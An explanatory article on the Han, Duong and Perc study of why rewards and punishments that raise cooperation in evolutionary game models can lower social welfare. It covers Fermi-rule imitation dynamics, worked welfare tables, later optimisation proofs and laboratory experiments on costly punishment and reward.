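# Incentives that raise cooperation but not social welfare: the study by Han, Duong and Perc and the related models of Ndidi Bianca Ogbo

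## The study, its authors and how it measures welfare

Social welfare is the total payoff of a population minus everything that players or an institution spend on incentives. Rewards for cooperating and punishments for refusing to cooperate can make cooperation more common but reduce social welfare, so the incentive that produces the most cooperation is often not the one that produces the most social welfare.

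The result belongs to evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread when people tend to copy whoever is doing better. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) reached it in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* by comparing incentives that players give one another with incentives from an outside institution. The Anh Han works at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, Manh Hong Duong at the University of Birmingham and Matjaž Perc at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. They posted a preprint in August 2024, and the Journal of the Royal Society Interface published the final article on 27 November. The Mathematica code has been public since October 2024. The three later worked with four colleagues on a review, *Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), which extended the argument to other routes to cooperation, such as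 reciprocity.

Ndidi Bianca Ogbo, who did not co-write the 2024 paper, completed her PhD in computer science at Teesside University in 2023 under Han's supervision. Her thesis was *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment*. She has also written with Han on related questions, for instance in Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*. She now leads the business computing degree at Ravensbourne University London.

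### The game

The players in the 2024 paper face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people meet once and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1 (the payoff that game theorists label R). If both defect, each earns 0 (P). If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 (S) and the defector earns 2 (T). In other words, a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other person receives 2.

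Defecting pays one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other person does. It earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. But the pair together earns 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does and 0 when neither does, so each act of cooperation adds one unit to the joint total.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole population. Suppose that 25 of 50 players cooperate and that each player's payoff is the average over encounters with the other 49. A cooperator then earns about −0.02 and a defector about 1.02. The 50 payoffs add up to 25, the number of cooperators, and the total matches that number for any other split too. The average payoff therefore equals the share of the population that cooperates. As long as nobody spends anything on incentives, maximising cooperation also maximises welfare, so any gap between the two must come from the incentives.

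### How behaviour spreads

Han and colleagues follow a population of 50 players. It is "well-mixed", which means that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and there are no neighbourhoods or networks. The population changes one player at a time:

1. Chance picks one player, who may now change strategy.
2. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, that player switches to a random strategy. Mutation stands for experiment or error.
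3. Otherwise the player looks at another randomly chosen member of the population and decides whether to imitate them.

The third step follows the Fermi rule, a standard formula in this literature. If the player's own payoff is u and the other person's is v, the probability of imitation is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − u)))

where β is the selection intensity, or how strongly players favour better-paid strategies. At β = 0 payoffs are irrelevant and imitation is a coin toss. As β grows, players copy those who earn more almost without fail and hardly ever copy those who earn less.

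In the game above, a defector earns about 1.04 more than a cooperator in a population of 50, however many cooperators there are. The extra 0.04 arises because players do not meet themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector. At β = 0.1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.53, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.47. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26.

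The small bias of 0.53 against 0.47 compounds over time. Each change depends only on how many players currently follow each strategy, so the process is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. With two strategies and 50 players there are 51 states, from no cooperators to 50. Paying to reward or punish others counts as a further strategy, which adds states but doesn't change the method. Mutation keeps the population from getting stuck when everyone behaves alike. Over a long enough run, the chain therefore spends a definite share of its time in each state, wherever it began, and these shares make up the stationary distribution.

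When mutations are very rare, the population is nearly always either all cooperators or all defectors, and a short formula gives the ratio of time spent in each state. Without incentives, at β = 0.1, the bias against cooperation multiplies across the 49 intermediate states, so the population spends about 164 times as long in full defection as in full cooperation, and the long-run frequency of cooperation is about 0.6%. An incentive shifts the payoff comparison in the Fermi rule. Because the effect of this shift also multiplies across the intermediate states, a modest shift can move the population from mostly defection to mostly cooperation.

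### From behaviour to welfare

Both of the paper's yardsticks are averages over the stationary distribution. Write p(s) for the long-run share of time in state s, C(s) for the number of cooperators in that state and N for the population size. Then

cooperation frequency = Σ p(s) × C(s) / N

where the sum runs over all states. For welfare, let W(s) be the sum of all the players' payoffs in state s, including any rewards they receive, any punishments they suffer and anything they themselves pay to reward or punish others. Let E(s) be what an institution spends in that state. In the paper's own formulas the payoff term is divided by N and the institution's expected spending is not, so subtracting one from the other as they stand would count every unit of spending 50 times. Dividing both by N puts them on the same basis:

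social welfare per head = Σ p(s) × [W(s) − E(s)] / N

E(s) is zero for peer incentives because the players bear the cost, which their payoffs already include. An institution's spending on incentives has to be subtracted separately.

For an institutional reward, the formula reduces to something simple. Let δ be the impact of the reward, that is, how much it adds to a cooperator's payoff, and let a be its efficiency, the payoff it delivers per unit spent. Each cooperator contributes 1 through the game and receives δ, at a cost to the institution of δ/a. Hence

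social welfare per head = cooperation frequency × (1 + δ − δ/a)

At a = 1 the reward is a pure transfer from the institution to the player, so it cancels out and welfare again equals the cooperation frequency. When a is below 1, some of the money is lost in the transfer, and a larger reward raises the first factor but shrinks the second. Punishment does not cancel out, because the institution pays and the defector also loses.

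This definition counts the institution's money as part of society's resources. A population full of well-rewarded cooperators can therefore still have low social welfare, because the loss falls on whoever funds the institution. That seems right for a government spending taxes, but less obviously so for a charity or a foreign donor, whose money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

### The earlier objective: enough cooperation at the lowest cost

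Before 2024, Han and Duong had both worked on a different problem, which was how an outside body can get a certain amount of cooperation while paying as little as possible. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, used the same payoffs with a population of 100. The outside body in their model rewards each cooperator, but only while the number of cooperators is at or below a cut-off. Their examples of such a body include the United Nations funding political parties and a wildlife organisation managing the species in a region.

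At β = 0.1, a reward of 5 per cooperator achieves 99% cooperation if the cut-off is at least 30, and a reward of 40 does so with a cut-off of only 4. A reward of 1 cannot achieve even 50% cooperation, because that would require a cut-off of 101 in a population of 100. A cut-off above the minimum that works can cost less, because if the payments stop too early, defection returns and the institution has to start again. Once cooperators make up about 90% of the population, they can maintain their share without payments.

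Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, turned this into a precise optimisation problem: minimise the expected spending, subject to a cooperation frequency of at least ω. For the payoffs above and rare mutations, the constraint becomes a floor under the impact of the incentive,

δ ≥ 1.04 + ln(ω / (1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1))

with N = 50. The 1.04 cancels the defector's advantage, and the second term supplies whatever extra push the target demands. Their cost function adds up all the spending from the appearance of a mutant until one strategy has taken over, so it is a total for an episode and not a long-run average like the one in the 2024 paper. When selection is strong, that total can fall as the incentive grows, because evenly balanced strategies take a long time to settle and the institution pays throughout. The cheapest policy may then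 overshoot the target.

This objective does not include what players earn. A unit lost to administration counts the same as a unit that reaches a cooperator. A punishment also counts the same as a reward of equal cost, even though the punishment reduces the defector's payoff. Duong and Han found that punishment is cheaper than reward once the incentive is strong enough to make cooperation more profitable than defection, because few defectors are then left to punish.

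A worked example shows how far the two objectives can diverge. It combines the payoffs of the 2024 paper with Duong and Han's formula for cooperation, and is not a result from either paper. It assumes 50 players, β = 0.1, rare mutations and a reward with efficiency a = 0.8, so a fifth of the money is lost. Spending, measured as a long-run average per head, rises with the reward, so the cheapest policy is always the smallest reward that meets the target.

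| Cooperation target | Smallest impact δ that meets it | Institution's spending per head | Social welfare per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 1.49 | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 2.45 | 3.06 | 0.39 |

Welfare peaks at about 0.57, when roughly 92% of the population cooperates. An institution that targets 50% cooperation spends too little, because each further unit of spending would at first bring in more than it cost. If the target is 99%, the institution spends too much, because it must pay nearly everyone a larger reward to win over the last few defectors. Both institutions meet their targets at the lowest possible cost, but they can't detect the mistake because the targets were set before anyone considered what the additional cooperation was worth.

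Less efficient rewards do more damage to welfare. At a = 0.5, the cheapest policy that secures 90% cooperation gives welfare of −0.44 per head, which is worse than leaving the population to defect. The best policy at that efficiency is a small reward that leaves cooperation at around 19% and welfare at about 0.05.

Later work from Han's group directly compares minimising cost with maximising welfare. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) started from the 2018 and 2021 models and replaced the old objective with total payoff minus external cost. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) then showed that the incentive that maximises welfare can be larger or smaller than the cheapest one that meets a cooperation target. The two objectives conflict most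 when a is above 1, because each unit spent then creates more than a unit of payoff. Maximising welfare then tends to require large rewards, while minimising cost still requires the smallest reward that meets the target.

However, their optimal values do not transfer directly to the 2024 paper. They add up welfare over an episode, as Duong and Han did with cost, so a population that takes longer to settle accumulates more welfare. At a = 1, this gives a single best reward, near the point where the two strategies are evenly balanced. Han and colleagues instead use a long-run average, in which welfare at a = 1 equals the cooperation frequency and keeps rising slowly as the reward grows.

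## Rewards and punishments between players

Han and colleagues begin with incentives that players pay for out of their own payoffs. They compare punishment and reward in two separate populations, so punishers and rewarders never meet. Each population has plain cooperators, defectors and one further type. In the first, this is a peer punisher, who cooperates and then pays ε to take δ away from a partner who defected. In the second, it is a peer rewarder, who cooperates and then pays ε to give δ to a partner who cooperated.

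With the payoffs from the previous section, the player named in each row earns these amounts against each possible partner:

| Population with punishers | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | 2 − δ |
| Punisher | 1 | −1 − ε | 1 |

| Population with rewarders | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a rewarder |
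|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 + δ |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rewarder | 1 − ε | −1 | 1 − ε + δ |

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 3. A punisher who meets a defector loses 1 in the game and gives up another 1 to punish, ending with −2. The defector gains 2 in the game and then loses 3, ending with −1. Their joint total is −3, compared with 1 for a plain cooperator and a defector. Two rewarders each gain 1 in the game, give up 1 to reward the other and receive 3, so their joint total is 6, compared with 2 for two plain cooperators.

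Punishment can therefore raise welfare only by making defectors rarer. A reward raises welfare whenever δ is larger than ε, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues ran both models with a mutation rate of 0.01 and ε fixed at 1, raising the efficiency δ/ε from 0 to 5 at several selection intensities. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when selection was weak and efficiency was high, but reward produced more welfare in most cases. As efficiency rose, welfare generally increased under reward and usually fell under punishment.

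Since the punisher's loss, ε, stays at 1, a more efficient punishment here is a harsher one. Reducing the punisher's loss while keeping the same impact would also make punishment more efficient, but would waste less. The result is therefore a reason for caution about severity more than about efficiency in general.

Punishers promote cooperation better than rewarders, partly because they do better against defectors. With δ = 3, a punisher finishes an encounter 1 unit behind the defector, while a rewarder finishes 3 behind. The other reason is that once defectors have gone, punishers have nobody to punish and earn exactly as much as plain cooperators, while rewarders keep giving rewards. In a population of 50, a plain cooperator earns about 1.06 more than a rewarder, because it collects rewards without giving any. Plain cooperators therefore tend to replace rewarders, and defectors then replace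 the plain cooperators.

At a selection intensity of β = 0.001, players hardly respond to payoffs, so the three strategies are about equally common in the long run. Two of the three cooperate, so cooperation is near 2/3 even when the incentive has no effect. A high level of cooperation at this setting therefore doesn't show whether incentives work.

At β = 1, cooperation stays very low at every efficiency up to 5. Defection is hard to escape because a single punisher among 49 defectors earns −2, while at δ = 5 the defectors earn about −0.06 on average. The punisher is then about seven times as likely to copy a defector as to be copied by one. At β = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times as likely. Punishers earn more than defectors once there are 17 punishers, but at β = 1 they almost never reach that number.

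Much harsher incentives remove this barrier. Han and colleagues found high levels of cooperation at β = 1 when they raised δ/ε as far as 100. At δ = 100, a lone punisher cuts every defector's average payoff to −2, the same as the punisher's own.

The pattern also held when they varied the mutation rate and the strength of the dilemma. More mutation made punishment worse for welfare because it kept introducing defectors to punish. Weaker dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation yields a higher payoff relative to mutual defection, made punishment slightly better for welfare, but only at β = 0.1.

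### How much of the result is built into the payoffs

When δ exceeds ε, a reward increases the players' total payoff. For example, if the giver gives up 1 and the recipient receives 3, two players who reward each other each gain 2 without producing anything more. Some real exchanges work this way, such as an hour of help from a skilled colleague, which may benefit the recipient far more than it burdens the helper. A cash bonus doesn't increase the total, because the recipient gains only what the giver pays.

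The case of β = 0 shows how much this assumption contributes, because behaviour then stays the same and any difference in welfare comes from the payoffs. The figures below are calculated from the model's rules, with 50 players, μ = 0.01 and ε = 1. Han and colleagues do not report them. Cooperation is 2/3 in every row.

| Impact δ | Welfare per head with punishment | Welfare per head with reward |
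|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

The table reproduces the main finding that welfare rises under reward and falls under punishment, even though neither incentive changes what anyone does. At δ = 3, welfare is 0.80 higher under reward than under punishment. About two-thirds of this gap is the surplus that rewards create, and the rest is the payoff that punishment destroys.

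If the surplus came from elsewhere in society, a reward would only move payoff around. Welfare with reward would then equal the cooperation frequency, which is 0.67 in this example and still above the 0.40 for punishment at δ = 3. But this ranking depends on the mutation rate. If mutations are very rare, punishers and defectors are hardly ever present together, so punishment barely reduces welfare. At β = 0.1 and δ = 3, the same payoffs then give 16% cooperation and welfare of 0.16 with punishment, compared with 12% and 0.24 with reward. Without the surplus, welfare with reward would drop to 0.12, and punishment would produce both more cooperation and higher welfare.

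The claim that punishment wastes resources depends on a steady supply of defectors, and the claim that reward adds to welfare depends mostly on δ being larger than ε. Neither assumption is unreasonable.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models are minimal. Players cannot punish cooperators, reward defectors, or make incentives conditional, for instance by rewarding only people who reward others. The models probably make punishment look better than it would if players could also punish cooperators. They probably make reward look worse than it would if rewards could be conditional, since plain cooperators undermine rewarders by taking rewards and giving none.

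The players in the model also have no foresight, so a defector does not start cooperating to avoid being punished. Punishment works only once it has been carried out, by lowering defectors' payoffs so that others are less inclined to copy them. People can respond to the threat of punishment alone, and this matters in laboratory experiments.

### Experiments with people

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) tested costly punishment with 104 students in Boston. Pairs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 so that the partner received 2 in one version of the game and 3 in the other. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner. Some participants could also pay 1 to make the partner lose 4.

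The option to punish raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4% of decisions in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the other. Average payoffs did not change significantly in either. In the first version, each act of cooperation added 1 to the pair's total and each punishment removed 5, so punishments cancelled the gains from cooperation even though they made up only 7.6% of decisions. The participants who punished most also tended to earn least, and the five highest earners in that version never punished.

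This is the nearest experimental counterpart to the 2024 result. *When Punishment Pays* objects that participants had to punish instead of cooperating, whereas in most of the literature players decide separately, after the game, whether to punish. It also argues that pairs don't need punishment, because a player can respond to defection by defecting. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts those who cooperated, while punishment can target the free rider.

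Experiments in larger groups normally use a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefits all of them. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes one by Gächter, Renner and Sefton with 207 people in fixed groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens a round. Each token put into the fund paid half a token to every member of the group, and a player could spend one token to deduct three from another player. The groups played either 10 or 50 rounds and knew how many.

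| Effect of allowing punishment, per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Tokens earned | −4.7 | about +3 |

The gain in the longer game came from both higher contributions and lower punishment costs. Each contributed token added half a token to the group's total, so the extra contributions were worth about 1.8 tokens per player in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. Punishment must therefore have cost about 6.5 tokens per player in the short game but only 1.8 in the long one. According to the University of Nottingham's account, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the possibility of punishment was enough to keep people contributing in the longer game, so they rarely had to use it. People in the 50-round games contributed more and punished less from the beginning.

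This contradicts any general claim that peer punishment lowers welfare. The gains from punishment can make up for the losses it causes if the group lasts long enough and the threat of punishment is usually enough to sustain cooperation. However, the participants could not easily take revenge, because punishment was anonymous and possible only once per round.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, studied what happens when players can retaliate against punishment. In Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds in groups of four. Some groups had no punishment, and others had one anonymous opportunity to punish per round. In the remaining groups, players kept the same identification number throughout and could answer punishment with further punishment.

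Average contributions were 5.2 tokens without punishment, 13.5 with anonymous punishment and 12.6 when players could retaliate. In the second half of the experiment, average earnings were 22.7, 27.7 and 24.3 respectively. Only anonymous punishment raised earnings by a statistically significant amount compared with no punishment. The two kinds of punishment produced similar cooperation, but when players could retaliate, spending on punishment did not fade in the same way, mostly because two groups fell into feuds. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were ten groups per condition and the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was not statistically significant.

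The best direct comparison of punishment with reward is *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, by Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009). They put 192 people into fixed groups of four for 50 rounds of a public goods game. After each round, depending on the condition, participants could pay 4 units to take 12 from another member, pay 4 to give another member 12, or choose between the two. Participants in the control condition could do neither. Both incentives had an efficiency of 3, as in the worked example above.

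Reward sustained contributions as well as punishment did, and the groups that could reward earned more. The lowest-earning group with rewards alone earned more than the highest-earning group with punishments alone. But much of that difference was possible because the experiment's design let groups with rewards earn more. Without rewards, a fully cooperative group could earn at most 32 units per person per round. With rewards the maximum was 56, because each player could also pay 4 to reward each of the three others and receive 12 from each of them. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the maximum possible, they found no significant difference between reward and punishment.

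The groups with punishment alone also earned significantly more than the control groups in the second half, which again suggests that punishment can raise welfare when a group stays together. When both options were available, groups that were more willing to reward good contributors contributed and earned more, while willingness to punish low contributors had no significant effect on contributions. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between conditions because it is a correlation across about ten groups.

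Rewards sustained cooperation better in this experiment than in the 2024 model, probably because participants met the same three people every round and could stop rewarding anyone who gave nothing back. Rand and colleagues note that rewards had been largely ineffective in earlier experiments that limited this kind of reciprocity. They also warn that punishment may do worse in places such as Greece and Oman, where low contributors often punish high ones, than in the United States or Britain.

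### Punishers and rewarders in the same population

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, August 2026) puts cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders into one model. It treats ε and δ separately instead of reporting only their ratio. It also adds an institution that can reward or punish any of the four types, including punishers and rewarders. A real institution might want to discourage punishers if it regards peer punishment as vigilantism, or rewarders if it regards peer reward as bribery.

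Their simulations place 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 lattice, where each player interacts with and imitates only its four neighbours. Two cooperators receive a payoff of 3 each, and two defectors receive 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. The four types start in equal numbers, and there is no mutation. The institution spends 1 per targeted player, and ε and δ each range from 0 to 3.

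Rewarding plain cooperators left cooperation at about the same level as having no institution. Rewarding both punishers and rewarders produced the most cooperation. Rewarding plain cooperators as well did not increase it further, and reduced it when ε was 0.6 and δ was 3. Against a cooperator, a defector earns 2 units more than another cooperator would, so cooperators who receive a subsidy of 1 remain easy to exploit.

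The size of the subsidy probably matters. In the paper's well-mixed model, a subsidy of 1 exactly cancels the defector's advantage and moves almost every starting population towards plain cooperation, although that state is not stable. The finding that such subsidies do little therefore applies to small subsidies on a lattice.

Peer incentives also need to be strong before the institution's choice of target makes any difference. With ε at 0.6 and δ at 1 or less, cooperation collapsed whichever types the institution rewarded or punished. Defectors survived in every outcome the authors mapped. Even the best institutional punishment policy, which targeted only defectors, preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation when δ was 3.

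Raising ε, the payoff a player gives up to reward or punish another, from 0 to 1 reduced welfare by as much as raising δ from 2 to 3 increased it. Subsidies to plain cooperators left welfare unchanged or reduced it. Rewarders raised welfare more than punishers did, and where rewarders were present, punishers added roughly nothing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a punishment lowers both players' payoffs, while a reward raises their total payoff whenever δ exceeds ε. The same surplus helps rewarders in the 2024 model.

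Cooperation was nearly eliminated when the institution punished the punishers. Punishing the rewarders reduced cooperation less, but it reduced welfare by about twice as much.

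## Rewards and punishments from an institution

Plain cooperators outcompete peer rewarders because they collect rewards without giving any. An institution does not play the game, so no player can outcompete it. The second part of the 2024 paper therefore needs only two strategies, cooperation and defection, and an institution that either rewards every cooperator or punishes every defector.

### What each payment does to welfare

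Each reward of impact δ changes social welfare by δ − δ/a, as in the formula given earlier, so it is a loss whenever a is below 1. A punishment of impact δ costs the institution δ/b, and the defector loses δ as well. Welfare therefore changes by

−δ − δ/b = −δ(1 + 1/b)

which is negative at every efficiency. For example, a reward of 1.2 with a = 0.7 costs 1.71 and wastes 0.51. A punishment of 1.6 with b = 3 costs the institution only 0.53, but it removes 2.13 from the total.

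The model counts everything a punished defector loses as a loss to society, which suits a prison sentence better than a fine. When a defector pays a fine, somebody else receives the money, so society loses only the cost of catching the defector and collecting the payment. The model therefore overstates the harm done by fines.

The number of people who receive the incentive also matters. When everyone cooperates, the institution has to reward all 50 players but has nobody to punish. When everyone defects, it pays no rewards but has to punish all 50. With the payoffs of the 2024 paper, and writing x for the cooperation frequency, welfare per head with reward is x × (1 + δ − δ/a), as before. With punishment it is

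x − (1 − x) × δ(1 + 1/b)

A strong reward with a below 1 is thus a permanent expense, while a strong punishment costs little once it has worked.

### The 2024 results

Han and colleagues compared the two incentives in a population of 50, with μ = 0.001 and β = 0.1. When a and b were equal, reward and punishment produced the same level of cooperation. Imitation depends only on the difference between two players' payoffs, and giving δ to the cooperator changes that difference as much as taking δ from the defector.

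The results for welfare were very different. Reward gave positive welfare over a much wider range of impacts and efficiencies, while punishment did so only when b was above 2. The incentive that maximized welfare also did not produce full cooperation. With a = 0.7, welfare peaked at an impact near 1.2, where Han and colleagues put cooperation at about 0.5. With b = 3, it peaked near 1.6, with cooperation at about 0.8. These cooperation figures are approximate, and the standard formula for rare mutations gives higher values at the same impacts, about 0.69 and 0.94. A mutation rate of 0.001 lowers those values only slightly.

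The table below shows the results of the two welfare formulas for incentives with an efficiency of 0.7, again with 50 players, β = 0.1 and rare mutations. These values are calculated from the model's rules, not taken from the paper.

| Impact δ | Cooperation | Welfare per head with reward | Welfare per head with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.05 | −1.07 |
| 1.0 | 45% | 0.26 | −0.89 |
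| 1.2 | 69% | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 99% | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 3.0 | over 99.9% | −0.29 | 1.00 |

Punishment is the worst policy in the table when it is weak, because it harms many defectors and gets few of them to cooperate, but the best when it is strong, because almost no defectors are left to harm. When both incentives have the same efficiency e, and e is below 1, reward gives more welfare than punishment until cooperation reaches (1 + e)/2, which is 85% here, and punishment gives more beyond that point. When e is 1 or higher, reward never gives less welfare than punishment.

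The published results for punishment do not fit this calculation. With b = 3, the formula gives welfare of 0.81 at an impact of 1.6 and 0.97 at an impact of 2, so welfare does not peak near 1.6. Strong enough punishment also gives positive welfare when b is well below 2. A mutation rate of 0.001 keeps a few defectors in the population, but too few to explain the difference. The results for reward fit much better, with a peak near 1.3 in the formula and 1.2 in the published results. The paper's preference for reward is therefore well supported when incentives are weak, but its finding against strong institutional punishment does not follow from the definition of welfare given above.

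### The break-even impact

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, published in May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues replaced simulation with proofs. They used a donation game, in which a cooperator pays c so that the other player receives B. The 2024 game is the case c = 1 and B = 2. Cooperation and defection pay equally well when the incentive has an impact of

δ₀ = c + B/(N − 1)

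The first term replaces what the cooperator gave up, and the second offsets the defector's small extra advantage in a finite population. In the 2024 game, δ₀ is the 1.04 in Duong and Han's formula.

The same reasoning works for a public goods game. Suppose that players meet in groups of n and that the group multiplies each contribution c by r and shares the result equally. The break-even impact is then

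δ₀ = c × [1 − r(N − n) / (n(N − 1))]

With 50 players, groups of five and contributions of 1 that triple in value, this is about 0.45. It is lower than in the donation game because contributors get back part of what they put in.

Duong and Han's formula, rearranged, gives the cooperation that any incentive produces when mutations are rare:

x / (1 − x) = e^(β(N − 1)(δ − δ₀))

At δ₀ the population spends half its time in full cooperation. In the 2024 setting, each additional 0.1 of impact multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 1.6. At β = 1, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 134, so nearly all of the change happens within a narrow band around δ₀.

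### The best reward

Nguyen and colleagues proved that when a is below 1 and selection is strong, the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to δ₀. The distance between the best non-zero reward and δ₀ shrinks at least as fast as 1/β.

The proof shows that a reward well below δ₀ is worse than none, because players still copy defectors and the institution pays for almost no change in behaviour. A reward well above δ₀ wastes money, because a smaller one would already achieve nearly all the available cooperation. An institution can therefore calculate δ₀ and search a small interval around it for the best reward, as the paper's algorithm does.

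In one of their examples, with 100 players, B = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, the best reward is zero when selection is weak. It jumps to a positive value at a critical selection intensity, then quickly approaches the break-even impact as selection strengthens.

Whether the best reward is zero depends largely on efficiency. A cooperator who receives the break-even reward adds B − c − δ₀(1/a − 1) to welfare, after subtracting the waste. This is zero when

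a = (c(N − 1) + B) / (NB)

which is 0.51 in the 2024 game. Below that efficiency, any reward large enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the player makes it worse than useless for society.

When a is above 1, no reward size maximizes welfare. The model has no diminishing returns, so welfare eventually rises without limit as the reward grows, although it can rise and then fall first if selection is strong enough. Real rewards do have diminishing returns. A small prize may be worth more to the winner than it costs, but a prize a thousand times larger probably won't be.

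### Two ways of adding up welfare

At a = 1, welfare levels off in the 2024 paper but peaks slightly above δ₀ in the 2026 paper. The first uses a long-run average, and the second adds up welfare over an episode. Each episode starts with a single mutant, equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators, and ends when one strategy has taken over. Nguyen and colleagues count only the steps at which both strategies are present, so their sum leaves out full cooperation and full defection. When mutations are very rare, those two states account for almost all of the long-run average, so the two methods measure mostly different parts of the process.

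Episode length is enough to explain why summed welfare peaks near δ₀. At a = 1, summed welfare is proportional to the number of cooperators added up over the steps of the episode, and episodes last longest near δ₀. A larger reward ends the episode sooner, but the sum leaves out its main benefit, the long period of full cooperation that follows.

Nguyen and colleagues' formulas contain a factor that measures the accumulated presence of cooperators. For 50 players, in the limit of very strong selection, this factor is about 4.5 below δ₀, 9.0 exactly at δ₀ and 5.5 above it. Moving from no reward to one that secures full cooperation therefore raises summed welfare by only about 22% at a = 1, while the long-run average rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

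For rewards with a below 1, the main conclusion holds under both methods. If a = 0.7 and mutations are rare, the reward that maximises long-run welfare has an impact of about 1.32 at β = 0.1, 1.12 at β = 1 and 1.05 at β = 10, so it also approaches δ₀ as β increases. But the methods differ on how large a must be for a reward to be better than none. Under very strong selection in the 2024 game, a reward near δ₀ is better by the summed measure only if a is above about 0.68. By the long-run average, it is better whenever a is above 0.51, because the average includes the cooperation that lasts after the episode ends.

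Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their assumption that mutants are equally likely to appear in a population of all cooperators or all defectors. They say that changing this assumption could substantially alter both the welfare results and the best policy. A population that cooperates nearly all the time would produce far more mutant defectors than mutant cooperators.

### Comparing reward and punishment

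Nguyen and colleagues also proved that when selection is strong, the best punishment is either zero or close to δ₀. In practice it was often zero. A positive optimum generally required a very large benefit from cooperation relative to its cost. Their main example uses B = 5 and c = 0.2, a ratio of 25.

This result does not carry over to the long-run average, where welfare with punishment keeps rising well beyond δ₀, as the table above shows. Every state in the summed measure includes at least one defector to punish, so the measure leaves out the period after the last defector has gone, when the institution spends little. Strong punishment therefore looks like a mistake under the summed measure and like the best available policy under the long-run average.

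Their final theorem compares a reward and a punishment with the same impact. If the two are equally efficient, reward gives at least as much summed welfare at every impact as long as the efficiency is at or above

(N − 2) / (N + 2(N − 1)H)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1). With 100 players this threshold is about 0.09, so reward wins even if the institution loses around 90% of its spending. If the reward's efficiency is above about 0.54, it wins however efficient the punishment is, even one that costs the institution nothing.

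At lower efficiencies, punishment can give more welfare than reward. With 100 players, B = 5, c = 0.2 and a reward efficiency of 0.3, reward gave more welfare at every impact when b was 0.45, but punishment gave more at intermediate impacts when b was 0.6.

The abstract describes the theorem as a comparison "for any given budget", but the theorem matches the impact on each recipient, not total spending. The number of recipients differs because rewards go to cooperators and punishments go to defectors. Leaving out full cooperation also favours reward, because the institution would then be paying to reward everyone. Leaving out full defection favours punishment, because the institution would then be paying to punish everyone, but this matters less once the incentive is strong enough for cooperation to prevail.

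### Paying only where it is needed

In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, published in December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues studied rules under which an institution stops payments when cooperation seems secure. Both this model and the one Nguyen and colleagues published in August 2026 put 10,000 players on a lattice with four neighbours each, but the December model has no punishers or rewarders.

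Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.8 and the cooperator earns nothing. Cooperators and defectors start in roughly equal numbers. In each generation, players compare scores and copy the most successful neighbour. There is no mutation. Each simulation lasts 50 generations, and the results are averages of ten runs.

The institution followed one of two rules:

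- Under the global rule, it paid every cooperator whenever the number of cooperators in the whole population was below a cut-off.
- Under the local rule, it paid a cooperator only when the number of cooperators among that player's neighbours was below a cut-off.

The global rule worked only when the cut-off was very close to the size of the whole population. The local rule could get the population to cooperate with a cut-off of 3, so the institution does not have to pay cooperators who are already surrounded by other cooperators.

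Among the local policies that achieved more than 90% cooperation with this cut-off, the cheapest paid about 2.6 per cooperator. Welfare was highest at a payment of about 3.0, which is roughly 15% larger. The policy with the highest welfare also had a higher total cost, and a cut-off of 4 gave a similar gap. At the paper's default efficiency of 1, rewards cancel out of the welfare total, so the gain from the larger payment must come from cooperation spreading faster or further.

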